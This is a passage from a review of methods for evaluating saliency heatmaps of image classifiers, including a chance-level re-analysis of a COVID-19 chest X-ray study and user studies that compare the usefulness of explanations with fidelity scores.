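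Shanklin and colleagues' argument does not make every score acceptable. Almost any formula that compares a model's outputs, even a poor one, could fit their common form, and they insist that each choice needs a justification. They leave out procedures that change the model, such as ROAR. They also accept that some disagreement is measurement error, and that the choice of replacement value can belong to either category.

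Both kinds of disagreement occur in published results. A correlation based on 20 alterations is noisy, and a monotonicity score that is nearly always 0 is uninformative, whatever the definition of faithfulness. Better procedures can fix these problems, but the head and the legs will still switch order even without any noise. An evaluator can often tell which kind of disagreement is present by repeating the test with more alterations and several kinds of replacement. If the disagreement shrinks, it was at least partly error, but if it stays the same, the scores probably measure different things.

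### Several scores and a random control

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of explanation methods to use several scores and to investigate why they vary. Klein and colleagues propose reporting the average and standard deviation of a method's ranks across many scores. The standard deviation would at least show that Guided Backprop's ranks vary widely, since its average is middling but it ranks first on some scores and last on others.

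The number of scores matters less than how much they differ. Several of the 11 faithfulness scores in LATEC remove parts of the picture in order of relevance and track the output, so an average over all 11 gives that one method a large weight. Reporting all five scores that agreed in DocXEval would add little to reporting one. A score for removing the marked pixels and another for keeping only those pixels provide more information. These two are best reported separately because an average would hide a conflict like the one between the head and the legs.

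A random control shows whether any of the scores are better than chance. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random orders of removal for each picture and found that Gradient×Input and DeepSHAP did worse than random when the least relevant pixels were removed first. In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's pointing score on one transformer was 0.55, below the 0.61 that a random point would score.

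A control that uses the image but not the model, such as an edge detector, also tests the score itself. The edge detector ranked first in one order of removal, but this could not have been because it explained the classifier well, so anyone using that score had reason to distrust the rest of the ranking.

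## Scores in published medical studies and in studies with users

A published localisation score is hard to interpret without a random control or the size of the masks. Cedro and Chlebus's study of chest X-rays gives neither, but readers can estimate the chance level from other publications about the same images.

### Chest X-rays with two kinds of mask

Cedro and Chlebus wanted to know whether larger networks are harder to explain. They trained four versions of the ResNet image classifier, with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, to distinguish X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people. Of the 4,369 images, they kept 292 COVID-19 and 145 healthy X-rays for testing. Accuracy was highest for the smallest network (98.4%) and lowest for the largest (95.9%).

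The heatmaps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and GradientShap, a related method that averages over random baselines and noisy copies of the image. Average rank accuracy was about 0.12 to 0.20 for COVID-19 and 0.24 to 0.31 for healthy lungs.

For patients, the score measures whether a heatmap finds the diseased areas. For healthy people, the masks cover both lungs, so the score measures only whether the heatmap stays inside the lungs. A random heatmap would also score higher with these larger masks, so the higher scores for healthy people don't necessarily mean that their heatmaps are better.

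Scoring both classes with lung masks would have made them easier to compare. In *COVID-19 Infection Localization and Severity Grading from Chest X-ray Images*, Tahir, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) produced these masks for all 33,920 X-rays in the collection from which Cedro and Chlebus took their images.

### Estimating the chance level

The COVID-19 masks come from Degerli, Ahishali and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Infection Map Generation and Detection from Chest X-Ray Images*. They trained networks to find infected pixels, and the best one correctly classified 84.00% of the infected pixels, 99.66% of the others and 99.22% of all pixels. If s is the infected share of all pixels, then:

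84.00 × s + 99.66 × (1 − s) = 99.22

This gives s = 0.028. Only 590 of the 3,099 test images show COVID-19, and the others have no infected pixels, so the infected share of a COVID-19 image averages about 0.028 × 3,099/590, or 0.15.

Three estimates put whole lungs at about 22% to 24% of the image. Dataset Ninja's *COVID-19 Dataset*, a page in an online catalogue, gives an average of 23.9% for 21,165 X-rays in a related collection. Dataset Ninja also gives 23.6% for healthy lungs in an older collection, whose masks Tahir and colleagues used to train their first networks. The accuracy and overlap figures that Tahir and colleagues report for their own lung masks imply about 22%.

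| Class | Explanation method | Rank accuracy of the four networks | Estimated chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Plain gradients | 0.175 to 0.199 | 0.15 |
| COVID-19 | GradientShap | 0.115 to 0.118 | 0.15 |
| COVID-19 | Integrated Gradients | 0.115 to 0.119 | 0.15 |
| Healthy | Plain gradients | 0.290 to 0.305 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Healthy | GradientShap | 0.243 to 0.249 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Healthy | Integrated Gradients | 0.248 to 0.251 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

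The apparent advantage of the healthy class mostly disappears. The best score is about 1.3 times chance in both classes. GradientShap and Integrated Gradients are close to chance for healthy lungs and below it for COVID-19. The estimates are approximate because they come from larger sets of images than the 437 in the test, but only a large error would make any of these scores look good.

Scores this low could mean the heatmaps are poor. Lungs are dark on an X-ray, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would tend to give them little relevance even if the network relied on them.

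The networks may also have used something other than the lungs. The COVID-19 X-rays in the collection come from different sources than the healthy ones, so a network could learn to tell them apart by typical differences in image quality or labelling. Even faithful heatmaps would then score low. Cedro and Chlebus did not test which clues their networks used, so readers cannot tell from the scores which explanation applies.

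Some studies do publish the share of pixels their masks cover. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) gives 2.6%, and points out that a model could classify over 97% of pixels correctly without detecting any pneumonia. The chance level for an image with pneumonia is higher than 2.6%, because fewer than a quarter of the images show the disease, so the marked area must average more than 10% in those that do.

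### Twelve tests and one difference

Cedro and Chlebus also calculated mass accuracy from positive relevance only and called it the "positive attribution ratio". Two scores, two classes and three explanation methods gave twelve sets of results, and they tested each for differences between the four networks. They found a significant difference in only one, the rank accuracy of plain gradients for COVID-19 (p = 0.02), where the 18-layer network scored higher than the 101-layer one. They rejected the hypothesis that larger networks are harder to explain.

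The eleven negative results are weak evidence about the networks. If a method's heatmaps were pure noise, all four networks would have the same expected score, the chance level, no matter how differently they worked. Eight of the twelve tests concern GradientShap and Integrated Gradients, whose rank accuracies are near or below the estimated chance level. Finding no difference in these tests could mean that the four networks are equally easy to explain, or that the heatmaps reveal little about any of them.

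Plain gradients, the only method clearly above chance, had lower p-values in its four tests (0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18) than the other methods had in their eight (0.27 to 1). The 101-layer network had the lowest average in all four plain-gradient tests. This suggests that the largest network may really have scored lower, but the evidence is not conclusive. Each pair of tests uses the same heatmaps, and twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the networks did not differ.

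The statistical test also made differences between the networks hard to find, because it treated their scores as if they came from separate sets of images when all four networks were scored on the same X-rays. Comparing the networks X-ray by X-ray would have removed much of the variation caused by mask size. Cedro and Chlebus also trained each network only once, so any difference they found could have come from chance variation in training rather than network size.

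### Separate scores for mammograms

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for medical devices that separates four properties of explanations: plausibility, fidelity, consistency and usefulness. Consistency means that similar images get similar explanations, and usefulness is whether the explanation helps people do their task. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices.

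They tested the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known place. A detector trained on larger lesions searched the images, and they explained its output with two methods. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how much the output changes. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the network's feature maps, which may include activity that has little to do with the lesion.

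Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions much better and also did better on fidelity. Lago and colleagues tested fidelity by replacing some of the network's learned weights with random ones, and by removing the area of the image that the heatmap marked most strongly. In each test, they measured how much the heatmap changed and whether the detector became less accurate.

Either measurement could have misled the evaluators if they had used it alone. Randomising the weights made the detector less accurate, as it would have done whichever heatmap they drew. This drop in accuracy could be mistaken for a sign that both methods had high fidelity, but it doesn't measure the difference between them. The heatmaps of both methods also changed when the evaluators altered the network or the image, so both methods could have passed a test of whether heatmaps change. The difference was clearer when the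 evaluators removed the most strongly marked area, which reduced accuracy for Ablation CAM but not for Eigen CAM.

This last result is the best evidence in the comparison because it depends on which pixels each method marked. A change in the heatmap is weaker evidence, since a random heatmap would change too. In one example, Lago and colleagues treat a large change in the heatmap as a sign of higher fidelity even though the detector's prediction stayed the same.

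The order of the tests also has a weakness. Lago and colleagues recommend checking consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and testing usefulness with medical professionals only if a method passes all three. This saves experts' time. But they also describe a flawed classifier that identifies sick patients by information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that reveals this flaw has high fidelity but low plausibility, so the plausibility check could reject a heatmap that a hospital especially needs to see.

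### Judging whether a classifier is right

Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which requires an experiment with people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran one of the larger experiments, described in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 lay users a picture with a classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was correct. Some users also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures from the training data. Some of the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and others from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small area that gives the class the highest confidence. As a control, one group saw heatmaps that highlight the most noticeable object without using the classifier.

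The table shows the average share of correct judgements for everyday photographs and for dog breeds. A third of the pictures had been altered to make the classifier mislabel them.

| Added to the answer and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
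| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heatmaps barely helped users with everyday photographs, and the two real methods did not differ significantly from the control. With dog breeds, users who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. A heatmap may correctly mark a dog's body without helping someone who cannot tell the breeds apart.

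Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether users judged a picture more accurately when its heatmap had a better score. They used the pointing game and two scores based on overlap with a box around the object. The correlations between score and accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases.

These are localisation scores, so the result doesn't show whether fidelity scores predict better decisions. The correlations may also understate the relationship, because on average only about two people judged each picture with each type of explanation, which makes the share of correct judgements for a single picture very noisy. They also cover only pictures that the classifier got right, so they cannot show whether a good heatmap helps people notice its errors.

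### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a fidelity score. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied pictures together with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without heatmaps, to test whether they had learned something general about the classifier.

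Participants did three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies mostly by the background. In the second, participants had to find out how a classifier used leaves to tell two plant families apart. The third used two species of fox that a classifier often confused. The table shows how accurate participants were relative to a group that saw no heatmaps, whose score is 1.

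| Heatmaps | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

After the last training session, participants who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers on the wolf and husky images, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmaps. The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps can show that a classifier uses the snow behind an animal, but they may be too coarse for the veins and edges of a leaf. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

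Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a fidelity score, calculated as 1 minus the deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the highest fidelity scores.

This comparison has only six methods per task, and the deletion score has known faults. Scores from different tasks are also not directly comparable, because the tasks used different classifiers and the deletion score depends on a classifier's confidence. A score without these faults might be more closely related to usefulness.

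Colin and colleagues suspect the main problem is that a heatmap shows which areas of an image influence a classifier, but not which features of those areas matter. If it marks a fox's ears, a user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when these areas looked more alike, and similarity was high for every method on the fox images.

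### Opinions, understanding and decisions

In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of an artwork they considered relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heatmaps. This measures plausibility, because it compares the heatmaps with the participants' view of what matters.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked people to rate heatmaps for sufficiency and trustworthiness. The ratings differed between three ways of training the classifier (p < 0.001). "Sufficiency" here is the raters' opinion, unlike the fidelity score of the same name. The small p-value shows that people reliably preferred some heatmaps to others, but it doesn't show that those heatmaps deserved more trust.

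Other studies set tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps of pictures with at least two objects. They did not know which text prompt had produced each heatmap, and they learned the correct target only after answering. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept with one of five candidates. Such tasks can show whether people understand what a heatmap marks, but not whether they make better decisions with the model.

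### Why a weak link does not refute a fidelity score

Colin and colleagues conclude that fidelity scores may no longer be suitable for guiding progress in the field. Their conclusion is a reasonable objection to using the scores in place of user tests, but it is not evidence that the scores fail to measure faithfulness. A heatmap that marks the fox's ears may be entirely faithful and still not give users the information they need. Highlights can also be useful but unfaithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

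An explanation can also become more useful without becoming more faithful to the model. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment with structured attention graphs, which are more complex explanations than heatmaps. Adding interactive arrows that pointed out similar images reduced people's response times by 30% and increased their accuracy by 30%, but did not change how well the explanation matched the model.

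Researchers could refute a fidelity score only by finding a case where it ranks a worse explanation above a better one, in a model whose workings they know. A study of users cannot provide such a case, because people may not benefit from a correct explanation, for example if they don't understand it, already know what it shows, or lack the expertise to act on it.
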